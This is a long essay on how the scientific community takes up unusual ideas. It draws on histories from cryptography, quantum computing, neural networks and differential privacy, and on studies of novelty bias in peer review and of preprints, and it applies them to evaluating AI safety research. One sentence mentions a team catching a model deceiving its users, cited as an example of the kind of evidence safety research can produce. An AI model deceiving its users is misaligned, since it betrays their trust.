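The idea survived because Wiesner had told a friend, Charles Bennett. In October 1979, Bennett swam up to Brassard, whom he had never met, off a beach in Puerto Rico and told him about quantum banknotes. Bennett and Brassard later invented quantum key distribution, in which two people build a shared secret key from photons. An eavesdropper who intercepts the photons has to guess how to measure each one. She guesses wrong about half the time, which causes errors in about a quarter of the bits. If the partners compare 20 bits that ought to match, the probability that they fail to detect her is 0.75²⁰, or about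 0.3%.

STOC rejected an earlier scheme by Bennett, Brassard and Breidbart in 1982. They dropped it because they soon thought of a better one, and it was not published until 2014, as *Quantum Cryptography II*. An engineering symposium accepted a one-page summary of the better scheme in 1983 and gave them a long slot to present it. The full paper came out in 1984, after a friend invited Brassard to speak on any subject at a conference in Bangalore, and Brassard jokes that it was published only because they didn't have to submit it.

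Hardly anyone took quantum cryptography seriously during the 1980s, so Bennett and Brassard built a prototype, and in October 1989 they used it to send a secret key across 32.5 centimetres. Brassard calls the machine mostly a joke. Its power supply made a different noise for each polarisation, so an eavesdropper could have learned the key by listening. Physicists nevertheless began to pay attention. Brassard credits the prototype less than he credits Artur Ekert, who reinvented key distribution in a different form and published it in Physical Review Letters, which physicists read. For years Bennett and Brassard had mostly been submitting their work to computer scientists, even though it depended on physics.

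Researchers accepted the science, but the products have found little use. Commercial systems existed by 2005, but Aaronson says the market has been extremely limited so far, and quantum banknotes are still impractical because nobody can keep the particles in their states for long enough.

### Quantum algorithms

Richard Feynman gave a keynote lecture on quantum computing in 1981, but for the next twelve years nobody found a practical problem that a quantum computer would solve much faster than an ordinary one. Some of the field's founders doubted that anyone would. Bennett called fast factoring of large numbers a "probably vain hope" in *Nature* in April 1993 (quoted in Bacon, *Prehistoric Quantum Algorithms*).

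Daniel Simon, then a postdoctoral researcher in Montreal, found an artificial problem that a quantum computer can solve in far fewer tries than an ordinary computer. A function takes strings of n bits and gives the same output for any two inputs that differ by a fixed hidden string, and the task is to find that string. An ordinary computer needs about 2^(n/2) tries, while a quantum computer needs roughly n. For n = 100, that is about a quadrillion tries compared with a few hundred at most.

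The committee for STOC 1994 rejected Simon's paper. In an interview published by Zierler (2025), *Peter Shor on the genesis of Shor's algorithm*, committee member Peter Shor recalls that his colleagues thought it an incremental improvement on a paper from the previous year and wondered whether they wanted another of "these crazy quantum computing papers". Accounts differ on whether Shor defended it. Shor (2022), in *The Early Days of Quantum Computation*, and Simon, in AWS's *Exploring Simon's Algorithm with Daniel Simon*, both say that Shor argued for the paper, but in the interview Shor regrets not having brought it up and made a fuss. FOCS accepted the paper later the same year, so the rejection delayed it by only about six months.

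Shor had meanwhile noticed that Simon's method finds a hidden repeating pattern, and that discrete logarithms, a problem on which some encryption depends, also involve such patterns. In April 1994 he solved that problem for a quantum computer and spoke about it at a Tuesday seminar. Later that week he extended the method to factoring. That weekend another researcher, Umesh Vazirani, phoned to ask about his factoring algorithm. Vazirani had heard a rumour that mistakenly replaced discrete logarithms with factoring, but by the time he called, Shor happened to have solved both.

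There were talks on Shor's algorithm at Cornell and Santa Fe in May, and a US government institute organised a conference on it in August. Shor's peer-reviewed paper appeared after these events. He remembers sending out unfinished drafts and then answering questions about mistakes he had already corrected.

Researchers accepted Shor's factoring algorithm long before they believed that a quantum computer could run it. Shor says that for the first few years everybody was convinced that such a computer could not be built. The physicist Rolf Landauer objected that errors would ruin any long calculation. A computation with N steps needs each step to be accurate to about one part in N, and factoring a number large enough to matter takes about a billion steps. Ordinary computers cope with errors by keeping spare copies, but quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown state. Shor then found a way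 to spread one quantum bit over nine, so that an error in any one of them can be corrected without copying the state. He and others later extended this to calculations in which the correcting equipment is also faulty. Landauer's objection was serious, and answering it produced some of the field's best theory.

### Neural networks

Neural networks took far longer than any of these to be accepted, and referees caused little of the delay. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt described the perceptron in a 1957 report and a 1958 journal article. The perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. After each mistake, it adjusts the weights slightly. The press and military funders were enthusiastic.

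In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book of proofs about what such machines can't do. The best-known limitation is that a perceptron with two inputs, each 0 or 1, can't answer "yes" when exactly one input is 1 and "no" otherwise. Suppose the weights are a and b, and the perceptron answers "yes" when the weighted total is greater than a threshold t. When both inputs are 0, the total is 0 and the answer must be "no", so t is at least 0. Each input alone must produce a "yes", so a and b are both greater than t. Then a + b is greater than 2t, which is at least t, so the perceptron wrongly answers "yes" when both inputs are 1.

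A network with an extra layer between input and output can solve this problem, but in 1969 nobody had a good way to train one. Minsky and Papert suspected that adding more layers would be fruitless. That guess was wrong, but many readers did not distinguish it from their proofs, which were correct. Their book probably gets too much blame for the collapse that followed, since enthusiasm was fading before it appeared.

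The missing method was backpropagation. It works backwards through the layers from the error in the network's output, using the chain rule from calculus to find how much each weight contributed to it. Paul Werbos described the method in his 1974 doctoral thesis at Harvard, which few people read. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it famous with a paper in Nature in 1986. By 1989 a group at Bell Labs was using it to read handwritten postcodes.

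Interest then fell again. During the 1990s and 2000s, many machine-learning researchers preferred methods with tidier mathematics that worked at least as well on the small datasets of the time. This was a sensible choice given the computers they had. A few groups carried on, partly through their own workshops.

The argument ended in 2012 at a yearly competition for programs that label photographs. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton trained a large network on 1.2 million images using two graphics cards. The network's five best guesses missed the correct label for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the next best team. Their rivals had already accepted the test as fair, so they could hardly dismiss the result, and within about two years nearly all the leading entries were neural networks. The method was recognisably the one from 1986 with some useful additions, but the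 data and the chips were new.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy met no comparable resistance at the start. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith published it in 2006 at a cryptography conference. They wanted to publish statistics about a group of people without revealing facts about any one of them. A method of publishing statistics is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases that differ only in one person's record, the probability of any set of results from one is at most e^ε times its probability from the other.

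An agency adds random noise with a typical size of 1/ε to a count before publishing it. With ε = 0.5, one person's presence can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^0.5, or about 1.65, and the published count will be wrong by two people on average. That error is negligible for a city but large for a street with twenty residents.

The US Census Bureau used a version of the method in 2008 for maps of where people commute. Google adopted it in 2014 and Apple in 2016, and in 2017 its four inventors won the Gödel Prize, a leading award in theoretical computer science. The Bureau then decided to apply the method to the 2020 census. Its staff were persuaded after they rebuilt individual records from the published tables of the 2010 census, matched them to commercial data, and correctly identified about 17% of the population.

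Many people who use census figures were not persuaded. Some demographers argued that random guessing would produce many of the same matches, and that the noise would damage statistics for small places. Alabama sued to stop the Bureau from adding noise. Theorists had accepted the definition within about ten years, but people were still disputing whether a census should use it long after the Bureau had decided to.

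### Where the time went

The last two columns of the table involve some judgement, because nobody announces the day on which a community changes its mind.

| Idea | First written statement | First peer-reviewed publication | First substantial use by others | General acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key cryptography | 1974 (Merkle) | 1976 (Diffie and Hellman); 1978 (Merkle) | 1977–78 | early 1980s |
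| Zero-knowledge proofs | 1983 | 1985 | 1986 | about 1990 |
| Quantum cryptography | about 1970 | 1982 | early 1990s | late 1990s |
| Quantum algorithms (Simon and Shor) | 1993–94 | 1994 | 1994 | late 1990s |
| Perceptron | 1957 | 1958 | early 1960s | about 2012, as multilayer networks |
| Backpropagation | 1974 | by 1986 | late 1980s | about 2012 |
| Differential privacy | 2006 | 2006 | 2008 | about 2017 among theorists |

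Merkle's 32-month delay is the longest confirmed in the records for a single venue. The zero-knowledge proofs paper was delayed about two years in total across five submissions, close to the rough estimate of 20 months for an ordinary conference paper today. Simon's delay was shorter. None of these authors was especially unlucky by the standards of today's machine-learning conferences.

The timing of uptake varied far more. Researchers took up Shor's algorithm before it was published, zero-knowledge proofs about a year after publication, and quantum cryptography roughly a decade after. Neural networks gained supporters twice and lost most of them each time.

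Merkle's referee and the committee that rejected Simon objected that the work was outside the mainstream, too small an advance or about a machine that did not exist. Neither seems to have found a mistake in the argument. So these cases are a reason to doubt referees' judgement of importance, but not to ignore a referee who has found a gap in a proof.

### The missing failures

The seven rows are a poor guide to how often a neglected idea is good, because they include only ideas that later succeeded. The rows would be the same whether referees had also rejected fifty bad papers or fifty thousand. NeurIPS did not accept 16,285 of the papers it received in 2025. Even if a hundred of those eventually proved as important as Simon's, which would be surprisingly many, a paper picked at random from the 16,285 would have about a 0.6% chance of being one of them.

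The same researchers also had ideas that failed. Merkle and Hellman designed another encryption system, based on the problem of packing a knapsack, and Adi Shamir broke its basic version in 1982. Brassard and his colleagues spent years on quantum bit commitment, which would let someone seal a choice that they couldn't change and nobody else could read early. At one point they thought they had an unbreakable scheme, but it had a flaw. Several attempts to repair it failed, and other researchers eventually proved that no such scheme can be unconditionally secure. Someone who backed these two projects because critics had underrated the same researchers before would have been wrong both times.

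The histories leave out forgotten good ideas as well as bad ones. Brassard thinks Wiesner's work might have been lost forever if he hadn't described it to Bennett, and nobody can count the ideas lost for lack of such a friend. We therefore can't use the histories to estimate what share of good ideas referees suppress, either. The stories also tend to grow more dramatic as people retell them, as the story of Wiesner's many rejections did.

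People also forget how quickly some ideas were accepted, because there is little to tell. Shor's algorithm is famous for what it does, but few people mention that specialists accepted it within weeks. In law and economics, which uses economic reasoning to analyse legal rules, one scholar remembered going from an idea to acceptance by a major law review in four days.

### Fields that grew and fields that stayed small

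That scholar's recollection appears in Muehlhauser's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), a report for Open Philanthropy. The report is more useful here than a list of vindicated ideas, because Muehlhauser included two fields that had hardly grown. His sample is still far from random, since he preferred cases that had good sources and that resembled research on the risks of advanced AI as it stood in mid-2016. He studied bioethics fairly thoroughly, and says his impressions of the other fields are even more likely to be mistaken.

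Bioethics grew fastest. In the 1960s, heart transplants and medical scandals raised questions that American doctors' organisations mostly did not want to deal with, so theologians and philosophers took them up. Foundations paid for the Hastings Center in 1969 and the Kennedy Institute of Ethics in 1971. Within three years, the Kennedy Institute had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students. A 1972 survey found no American medical school that required a course in medical ethics, but 84% of schools required one by 1984. Muehlhauser estimates that private funders had spent $10 million to $20 million on the field by the end of the 1970s.

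He takes no position on whether this was good for medicine, and notes that people still debate it. Such wide uptake shows that a field met a demand. In Europe, where medical societies had kept control of the subject, bioethicists had much less influence, though there is no reason to think their arguments were worse.

Law and economics also entered the mainstream of academic law, but more slowly than its four-day acceptances suggest. It began at the University of Chicago in the 1940s and 1950s and wasn't mainstream until the 1980s. Henry Manne, one of its organisers, ran economics courses for law professors and judges, and 40% of federal judges had attended one by 1990. Conservative foundations then paid for centres at leading law schools. Because the field had wealthy supporters who liked its conclusions, its growth is only weak evidence that those conclusions were right.

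The two fields that stayed small are cryonics and molecular nanotechnology. Cryonics, the freezing of people in the hope that future medicine can revive them, began in the 1960s, and companies had frozen only about 250 people by the time of the report. Molecular nanotechnology, the proposal to build objects atom by atom with tiny machines, has had advocates since the mid-1980s. When the US government funded nanotechnology on a large scale, the money went to more feasible chemistry and materials science, and the programme largely excluded Eric Drexler, who had founded the field.

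Muehlhauser's simplest explanation is that the central claims of both fields may be unworkable. But he also describes how early advocates behaved in ways that could have hurt the fields even if the claims were sound. They wrote for the general public before they had done much technical work, and they were dismissive of scientists in neighbouring fields. Those scientists resented the publicity and excluded them. According to a history by a cryonics supporter, specialists in freezing living tissue changed their society's rules to keep cryonics supporters from joining. Muehlhauser is very unsure how much difference any of this made.

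For decades, supporters of both fields could have told the same story as Merkle or Wiesner, of experts who refused to engage, a few loyal donors and an idea ahead of its time. But they had no result that a hostile chemist or biologist would have to accept. Bennett and Brassard had that kind of result in 1989, although their demonstration was noisy and crossed only 32.5 centimetres.

### Whether a field needs 30 to 40 years

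A commenter on an effective altruism forum argued that major, intellectually demanding fields usually take at least 30 to 40 years to mature. In his view, the founders' ideas are so attractive that the first wave of young researchers merely adds details, and serious criticism comes only from the next generation, 20 or 30 years later. He knew of no case where anyone had sped this up. Since AI alignment was perhaps 10 to 15 years old, he concluded that it needed at least another 25 to 35 years, though his own figures imply 15 to 30.

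The cases here don't support a standard timescale. From first written statement to general acceptance, zero-knowledge proofs took about seven years, public-key cryptography under ten, differential privacy about eleven, quantum cryptography nearly thirty and neural networks about fifty-five. Bioethics went from a handful of scholars to a requirement in most American medical schools in roughly twenty years, while law and economics took thirty or forty. Most of the short times are for single ideas within an established discipline, which already had journals, jobs and competent critics, so a whole new field needs longer. Even so, the range is too wide for 30 to 40 years to be a very useful forecast.

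The choice of starting date can also change the measured time to acceptance by more than a decade. Quantum computing took about fifteen years to win general acceptance counting from Feynman's lecture, and almost thirty counting from Wiesner's manuscript. In *Micro Summaries on How Each Field Became Self-Sustaining*, Snodin and Kinniment built a timeline for each of several technologies before trying to explain its growth, and they still call their explanations speculative.

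Criticism doesn't have to wait for a new generation in fields where people can check each other's work. Shamir broke the knapsack system within a few years. Other theorists proposed a rival kind of interactive proof in 1985, the year zero-knowledge proofs were published, and researchers soon showed that the two kinds were equally powerful. Landauer raised his objection to quantum computing about a month after Shor's discovery. The commenter's account may fit subjects where a founder's vision is hard to test, which is more true of some of AI safety's early theory than of experiments on current models.

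People have sometimes managed to speed up a field's growth. Muehlhauser got the sense from his reading that bioethics would have grown much more slowly without its early funders, though he admits this is hard to know. He found that the obvious methods, such as paying for workshops, fellowships, courses and research centres, often work.

New tools may matter more than generational turnover. Krauss (2025), in *New scientific fields are triggered by powerful new methods*, traced the origins of more than 350 fields and attributes them to new methods and instruments. Neural networks fit this well, since their supporters couldn't win the argument until they had large datasets and fast chips. Zero-knowledge proofs needed only pencil and paper, and other theorists extended them within about a year of their inventors settling on good definitions. Agent foundations is much closer to zero-knowledge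 proofs, so its supporters can't explain decades of slow uptake by a lack of equipment.

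## Whether unusual work waits longer

Hardly anyone writes the history of an ordinary paper, so famous rejections can't show that unusual ideas wait longer than ordinary ones. Researchers who study science have compared unusual and ordinary work in large samples, mostly from biology and medicine. The answer depends on what counts as resistance to new ideas. Readers take longer to cite unusual papers. Reviewers may mark down the most unusual grant proposals, but journals seem to accept unusual papers slightly more often than ordinary ones. Leading scientists discourage newcomers from entering their fields, though they seldom seem to block them directly.

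### Scoring a paper's novelty

Researchers estimate a paper's novelty from its reference list because nobody can read hundreds of thousands of papers and judge how original each one is. They assume that a paper probably combines ideas in a new way if it cites two journals that no earlier paper has cited together.

Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, scored the novelty of 661,643 papers published in 2001 across all disciplines. They looked for pairs of journals that a paper cited but that no earlier paper since 1980 had cited together. They gave each new pair a higher score the further apart its two journals were, treating journals as close if researchers usually cite them alongside the same other journals.

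Suppose that in the previous three years, papers cited journal A together with journals C, D and E 3, 0 and 5 times, and journal B together with the same three 6, 2 and 3 times. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 18 + 0 + 15 = 33. Dividing this by the lengths of both lists (the square root of the sum of each list's squares, here √34 and √49) gives a similarity of about 0.81. A paper that pairs A and B for the first time adds 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 to its novelty score. If A and B had never been cited with any of the same journals, the pair would add 1. The paper's score is the total for all its new pairs.

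Wang and colleagues illustrate the method with a 2001 paper by Peter Klein's team on valproic acid. Doctors had long prescribed this drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder without knowing how it worked. Klein's team showed that it blocks an enzyme involved in switching genes off. The paper cited 42 journals, which form 861 pairs. Nine pairs were new, including *Gene Expression* with the *Journal of Clinical Psychiatry*. The nine scored 6.89 in total, or about 0.77 each, so most linked journals from distant subjects. The total put the paper in the top 1% of its field for novelty. The paper also became one of the most cited 1% of papers, and other researchers began testing the drug against cancer.

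The method works well for Klein's paper, but it misses some kinds of originality. A new instrument or an unexpected observation can transform a subject even if the paper reporting it has an ordinary reference list. About 89% of the papers had no new pairs and scored zero. Merkle's first submission on public-key cryptography cited no earlier work, so the method could not have scored it.

### Slow readers

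Wang and colleagues called a paper highly novel if its score was in the top 1% for its field. They counted citations for 15 years and compared these papers with papers that had no new pairs, adjusting for field, number of authors, number of references and international collaboration. The highly novel papers had 57% higher odds of being among the most cited 1% in their field.

Over periods shorter than three years, however, highly novel papers were less likely than the others to be among the most cited, and they were clearly ahead only from the fourth year. Moderately novel papers, which had at least one new pair but a lower score, were behind over periods shorter than five years and clearly ahead only after nine.

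Much of the eventual success of highly novel papers came from other fields. They had 95% higher odds of being among the papers that other fields cited most. In their own field they were at a disadvantage for the first seven years and never gained a clear advantage. A funder who consults only specialists in a paper's own field is therefore asking the people least likely to be impressed by an unusual combination.

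The 57% increase is small in absolute terms, raising the chance of reaching the top 1% from about 1% to about 1.6%. Highly novel papers also had 15% higher odds of finishing in the least cited tenth. A funder should therefore not treat two years with few citations as either a good or a bad sign for an unusual paper.

Other researchers have studied late recognition without measuring novelty. In *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science* (2015), Ke, Ferrara and colleagues examined 22 million papers with at least one citation. A "sleeping beauty" is a paper that people ignore for years and then suddenly cite heavily. To score each paper, the researchers drew a straight line from its citation count in its first year to the count in its most-cited year. For each year in between, they divided the gap between the line and the actual count by the actual count (or by 1 if there were no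 citations), then added up the results.

A paper might get no citations until its tenth year after publication, when it gets 20. The line from zero to 20 rises by two citations a year, so the gaps between it and the paper's actual citations are 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 18. They add up to a score of 90, well within the top 1%, which begins at about 33. A paper whose citations grow steadily scores zero.

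Ke and colleagues concluded that sleeping beauties are far from exceptional, and found no natural boundary between them and other papers. *"Smart Girls" versus "Sleeping Beauties" in the Sciences* (2016) describes delayed recognition as more or less rare, and says that well-cited papers commonly earn most of their credit within three to five years. The two descriptions are compatible, because papers with very delayed recognition can be rare even if no natural boundary separates them from the rest.

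The late citations came mostly from other disciplines. For about 80% of the 1,000 most extreme cases, at least three quarters of the citations were from outside the paper's own discipline. In 1977, for example, Zachary published a study of conflict in a small social group, and hardly anyone noticed it for about 30 years. Then researchers developing ways to find communities in networks adopted his data as a standard test. The recognition came late because a new field came to need an example of this kind, not because anyone had been resisting Zachary's ideas.

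The chance of a late awakening also falls rapidly the longer a paper goes almost uncited, according to an earlier study cited in *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015). The case for a theory is therefore much weaker after ten years without citations than after three.

All these studies measure recognition by citations, which are a weak measure of truth. Researchers cite a paper because they use its method, need background, or think it is wrong. The report of Washoe signing "water bird" could have earned citations for a decade before Terrace checked his own videos. Measured recognition also depends on whose citations a study counts. *Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research* (2018) measured late recognition in some 850,000 papers, once using citations from papers and once using citations from patents. The correlation was only 0.09, so the papers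 that scientists recognized late were mostly different from those that inventors recognized late.

### Proposals and finished papers

Every paper in Wang's sample had been published, so slow citation doesn't show that reviewers are prejudiced. The highly novel papers did appear in journals with impact factors about 17% lower than comparable papers' journals had (a journal's impact factor is roughly its recent citations per article). Higher-impact journals may have rejected them, or their authors may not have submitted them there. To find out which, researchers also need to see the rejected work.

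*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment within a real grant competition at an American medical school. The school invited short proposals for research on hormone-related disease and received 150. The researchers recruited 142 accomplished scientists from the school and randomly assigned each 15 proposals to score from 1 to 10. Evaluators and applicants did not know one another's names. A librarian labeled each proposal with standard medical keywords, and the researchers measured a proposal's novelty as the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the medical literature.

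After adjusting for topic, the applicant's record and the proposal's format, Boudreau and colleagues estimated that the most novel proposal would score 2.67 points lower than the least novel. Most of this penalty fell on the most novel fifth of proposals. Among less novel proposals, a little more novelty raised the score.

But the estimate depends heavily on the adjustments. Without them the penalty was only 0.25 points, with a standard error of 0.20, so it could easily have been zero. Boudreau and colleagues argue that the adjustments remove differences in quality and topic that were hiding the penalty, and they found that adding more adjustments generally made it larger. But they had the details needed for the adjustments only for applicants from the host university, which left 689 scores. At about 14 scores per proposal, that is only about fifty proposals, which is few for so many adjustments.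 They also could not rule out that very novel proposals really were less promising.

An earlier version of the work, a 2012 working paper, found a smaller effect. According to Innovation Growth Lab's summary, a one-standard-deviation increase in novelty lowered a proposal's expected rank by 4.5 percentile points, or about seven places out of 150.

The experiment's other finding is more reliable because it rests on the random assignment. Scientists whose own work was closest to a proposal scored it about one point lower than those whose work was furthest from it. Boudreau and colleagues think experts give lower scores because they notice more faults. If close specialists judge one agenda and generalists judge another, a funder comparing the two could therefore prefer the second merely because its judges knew less.

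Unusual work seems to do better as a finished paper than as a grant proposal. In *Is novel research worth doing?*, Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022) analysed confidential records of 27,323 submissions to *Cell*, *Cell Reports* and 47 physics journals. Karim Lakhani worked on both this study and the grant experiment, so the difference is unlikely to come from rival camps of researchers.

They measured how unusual each pair of cited journals was by comparing how often papers cited the two together with how often that would happen if citations were shuffled at random. A paper's novelty score came from its more unusual pairs, and its conventionality score came from its median pair. A paper can score highly on both if most of its pairs are common and a few are unusual.

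The journals accepted 32% of the submissions in the sample. They accepted the most novel fifth 5.9 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth, after adjustments. But they also accepted the most conventional fifth 19.9 points more often than the least conventional fifth, and papers that were both novel and conventional generally did best. A safety researcher with an unusual idea would therefore do well to connect it to work that referees already know, even if forum readers wouldn't need the explanation.

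The preference for novelty came mostly from editors. Overall, reviewers neither favoured nor penalised novelty much, and they did not disagree more about novel papers. At *Cell*, among papers that reviewers liked equally, editors accepted the most novel fifth 18.1 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth.

Teplitskiy and colleagues usually calculated novelty from a paper's published version, so they had to leave out papers they couldn't trace to a later publication, including about half of *Cell*'s rejected submissions. This gap is serious because the study would overstate how favorably journals treat novel work if researchers were more likely to give up on very novel papers after a rejection. The team confirmed its results with 2,778 original manuscripts, but all of those had published versions too. The results are good evidence against a strong, general prejudice among referees,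 but weaker evidence that novelty helps.

Teplitskiy and colleagues discuss a model by Gross and Bergstrom that could explain why proposals and papers fare differently. Reviewers have reason to doubt a surprising idea at first. Results in a finished paper can overcome that doubt, but a grant applicant has no results yet. Reviewers could then reject surprising proposals and welcome surprising papers without being prejudiced.

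This explanation fits AI safety well. A team that has caught a model deceiving its users can show the logs and comparison runs, while a group with a five-year research agenda can mostly offer arguments. Agent foundations is in between, because a finished proof can be checked but doesn't show that its definitions are the right ones.

### What happens to rejected papers

Papers that one journal rejects and another publishes get fewer citations, on average, than the typical paper in the journal that publishes them. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* found that the rejected papers earned about 40% as many citations, and that they were cited less at 93% of the journals. This is a fairly good comparison because both groups had the benefit of the same journal's name. If referees regularly turned away the best work, the rejected papers should have done well.

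*The Validity of Peer Review in a General Medicine Journal* followed 331 papers that one medical journal rejected. Other journals published 243 of them, on average 8.8 months later than the papers the first journal accepted. The accepted papers received 8.1 citations each in three years, compared with 5.2 for all submissions. But three years is too short to judge novel work by its citations, since the highly novel papers in Wang's study moved ahead in citations only in the fourth year.

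The example closest to computer science is a journal about computer simulations of societies. Its articles averaged 34.4 citations, and the papers it rejected that later appeared in other journals averaged 13.7, according to *Assessing peer review by gauging the fate of rejected manuscripts*. The standard deviation for the rejected papers was 28.5, about twice their average, so a few must have been cited far more than the average.

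None of these comparisons separates novel papers from conventional ones. Referees could be right about most papers but wrong about the few most unusual ones, and the averages would barely change. Still, the averages mean that a rejection by itself is a mildly bad sign.

### After a leading scientist dies

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested a version of this claim on 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. It identified 3,076 small fields from the subjects of these scientists' recent papers, and compared them with 31,142 similar fields whose leading scientist was still alive.

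After a death, the scientist's former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the field than the comparison would predict, while people who had never worked with the scientist published 8.6% more. The number of papers by these non-collaborators that reached the most cited 1% rose by about 38%, but the number of their least cited papers did not increase. Most of the extra authors came from outside the field. They worked on its central questions but drew on newer ideas and rarely built on the dead scientist's papers.

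The leaders could hardly have blocked all these people themselves. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on a panel that judged grants for the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, and only three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a famous person. After the death, non-collaborators' output rose by about 13% in fields that lost a more heavily cited scientist, compared with 4% in the others.

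Friends of the dead scientist may have exercised more direct control. Papers by non-collaborators rose by about 14% in fields where few or none of these friends had recently served on those grant panels, but did not clearly rise where more of them had. Azoulay and colleagues treat this as suggestive, because the two groups of fields could differ in other ways.

Established groups therefore seem to keep some good newcomers away, but the effect is modest, and it isn't clear that this harms science as a whole. The newcomers published no more in total than before, because they moved their effort from other subjects. Azoulay and colleagues add that a strong leader may help a very young field by giving its members shared assumptions and methods to build on. The new papers also rarely overturned what the field already believed, so the opponents Planck described may have been delaying mainly useful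 additions rather than revolutionary ideas.

### From the life sciences to machine learning

These numbers don't transfer directly to machine learning. The scoring method is based on new pairs of journals in a paper's references, but machine learning researchers mostly cite conference papers and preprints. A paper that cites only NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR papers contains no new pair of journals, however unusual its idea. Citations might also be delayed less in a field where people read new work within days, although readers could still be slower to cite unusual papers than ordinary ones.

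Late recognition happens in computing. *Delayed Recognition; the Co-citation Perspective* (2020) found 1,196 pairs of papers that researchers began citing together only after a long delay. Computer science had the third most pairs, after biochemistry and physics. These are totals, so they don't show whether late recognition is more common in computing than elsewhere.

The result on journals is the hardest to apply to machine learning. Novel papers did well at *Cell* because its editors wanted them and could overrule lukewarm reviewers. An area chair at a machine-learning conference may like an unusual paper but have little time to defend it, and some papers need defending, as Simon's paper on quantum algorithms did in 1994. Novel papers could therefore do worse in machine learning than at the journals that Teplitskiy and colleagues studied.

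Barriers to newcomers are probably lower in AI safety than in the life sciences. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their findings to fields organised differently from the life sciences, and suggest that fields where people work alone or in very small groups may change more easily. Agent foundations fits that description fairly well. In machine learning, outsiders submit huge numbers of papers. ICLR accepted a smaller share of the papers from teams without a qualified reviewer, but those papers may have been weaker, so this doesn't show that insiders were keeping newcomers out.

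Of the three problems, slow readers are the most likely to affect AI safety, particularly work that combines distant subjects. An evaluator should give such work about four years before counting a lack of citations heavily against it, and should look for citations in neighbouring fields as well as in machine learning. That time has passed for "Logical Induction", which dates from 2016 and has now had even the nine years that Wang's moderately novel papers needed.

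## What preprints and workshops change

Merkle waited 32 months for a journal to publish his puzzles. With a preprint, he could have had readers in the first week, and Simon could have saved about six months. Preprints would have done little to speed up the acceptance of neural networks, which needed data and fast chips. A preprint removes the wait for readers, which was the smaller part of the delay in the longest cases. Whether the field also judges the work sooner depends on what readers do with the extra time.

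### Earlier readers

In mathematics, articles with a preprint are first cited only a little sooner. In *The potential of preprints to accelerate scholarly communication*, Aman (2013) compared articles with and without an earlier arXiv preprint. In three mathematics journals, those with a preprint were first cited six, ten and twelve weeks sooner on average. Mathematics journals take about eight months to accept a paper, so most of the time gained by posting early didn't lead to earlier citations. Mathematicians need time to absorb a proof and write something that uses it. Aman also took the citation data for these journals from Scopus, a database of mainly published work, so she would have missed most citations in other preprints.

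Larivière, Sugimoto and colleagues (2013) studied all 744,583 papers that arXiv held in March 2012. The time between a paper's arXiv and journal versions had shortened, but it was still longer in mathematics than in physics. Researchers cited arXiv versions sooner than journal articles and also stopped citing them sooner. Larivière and colleagues also review earlier work in which readers of four astronomy journals almost entirely stopped opening the arXiv version once the journal article appeared. They cite evidence that authors with a strong citation record post more preprints, so part of any citation advantage for preprints comes from who wrote them.

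Preprints matter more in machine learning. Sutton and Gong searched arXiv for the papers of 63 selective computer science conferences and found 23% of those from 2017, compared with 1% ten years earlier. Of the 2017 papers on arXiv, 56% had been posted before or during review. Practice varied widely between subjects. ICML published 427 papers that year, and 204 of them were on arXiv before the conference accepted them. The figure was 26 out of 290 at ACL, the main conference on language processing, which required authors to declare any preprint. These counts are nine years old, and they were slightly too low to begin with because Sutton and Gong counted only papers whose titles matched exactly.

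They also describe well-known cases in which follow-up work appeared in the same conference session as the original paper. These cases are good evidence that preprints can help researchers build on a paper months sooner, but weaker evidence about how soon the field judges whether the paper is right, since a researcher can build on a result in a few weeks without checking it.

Users can judge some preprints without peer review. ADADELTA, a method Matthew Zeiler posted in 2012 for adjusting the size of the steps a neural network takes as it learns, had over 3,000 citations by 2019 without any peer-reviewed publication. Anyone training a network could try it and soon see whether it helped. Nobody can test a definition of ideal reasoning this way, so a preprint in agent foundations lets specialists start evaluating the work sooner, but they may still need years to judge it.

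### How many preprints reach a peer-reviewed venue

In the largest study of what happens to computer science preprints, *How many preprints have actually been printed and why*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2023) followed 141,961 papers posted on arXiv from 2008 to 2017. About 66% later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue under the same title and 11% under a changed one. The study found no peer-reviewed version of the other 23%, roughly 32,500 papers, including ADADELTA.

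The team first matched preprints to publications using arXiv's records, which listed the venue or the published article's permanent identifier for 28.7% of the sample. They then searched two bibliographic databases for papers with the same title whose authors included the preprint's first author, which matched another 37.0%.

Retitled papers were harder to find, so the researchers trained a language model to judge whether two different titles belonged to the same paper. The matching pairs in the training data came from preprints whose titles had changed between versions. One paper with four titles gave six pairs. The non-matching pairs combined preprints with similarly titled papers by other people. The researchers counted a match when the model rated the titles more likely than not to belong together and the preprint's first author was also an author of the published paper.

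The program was right on 78% of the test examples, so the 11% is the least certain part of the result. If a quarter of those matches were false, the total would fall from 77% to about 74%. Any matches the program missed would raise it again.

The 77% total also overstates a new preprint's chance of reaching a peer-reviewed venue. Lin and colleagues counted book chapters and reports as well as journals and conferences, whatever their standing. They also included papers that authors had posted only after publication, which were certain to count as successes. A new preprint's chance of reaching a leading conference was much lower than 77%.

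Some of the remaining 23% of preprints were submitted but never accepted, and others were never submitted. Some were published but not matched, because the databases don't cover every venue and the program will have missed some retitled papers. A few were accounts of arXiv by its own staff, who didn't intend to publish them elsewhere. Lin and colleagues did not estimate the size of each group.

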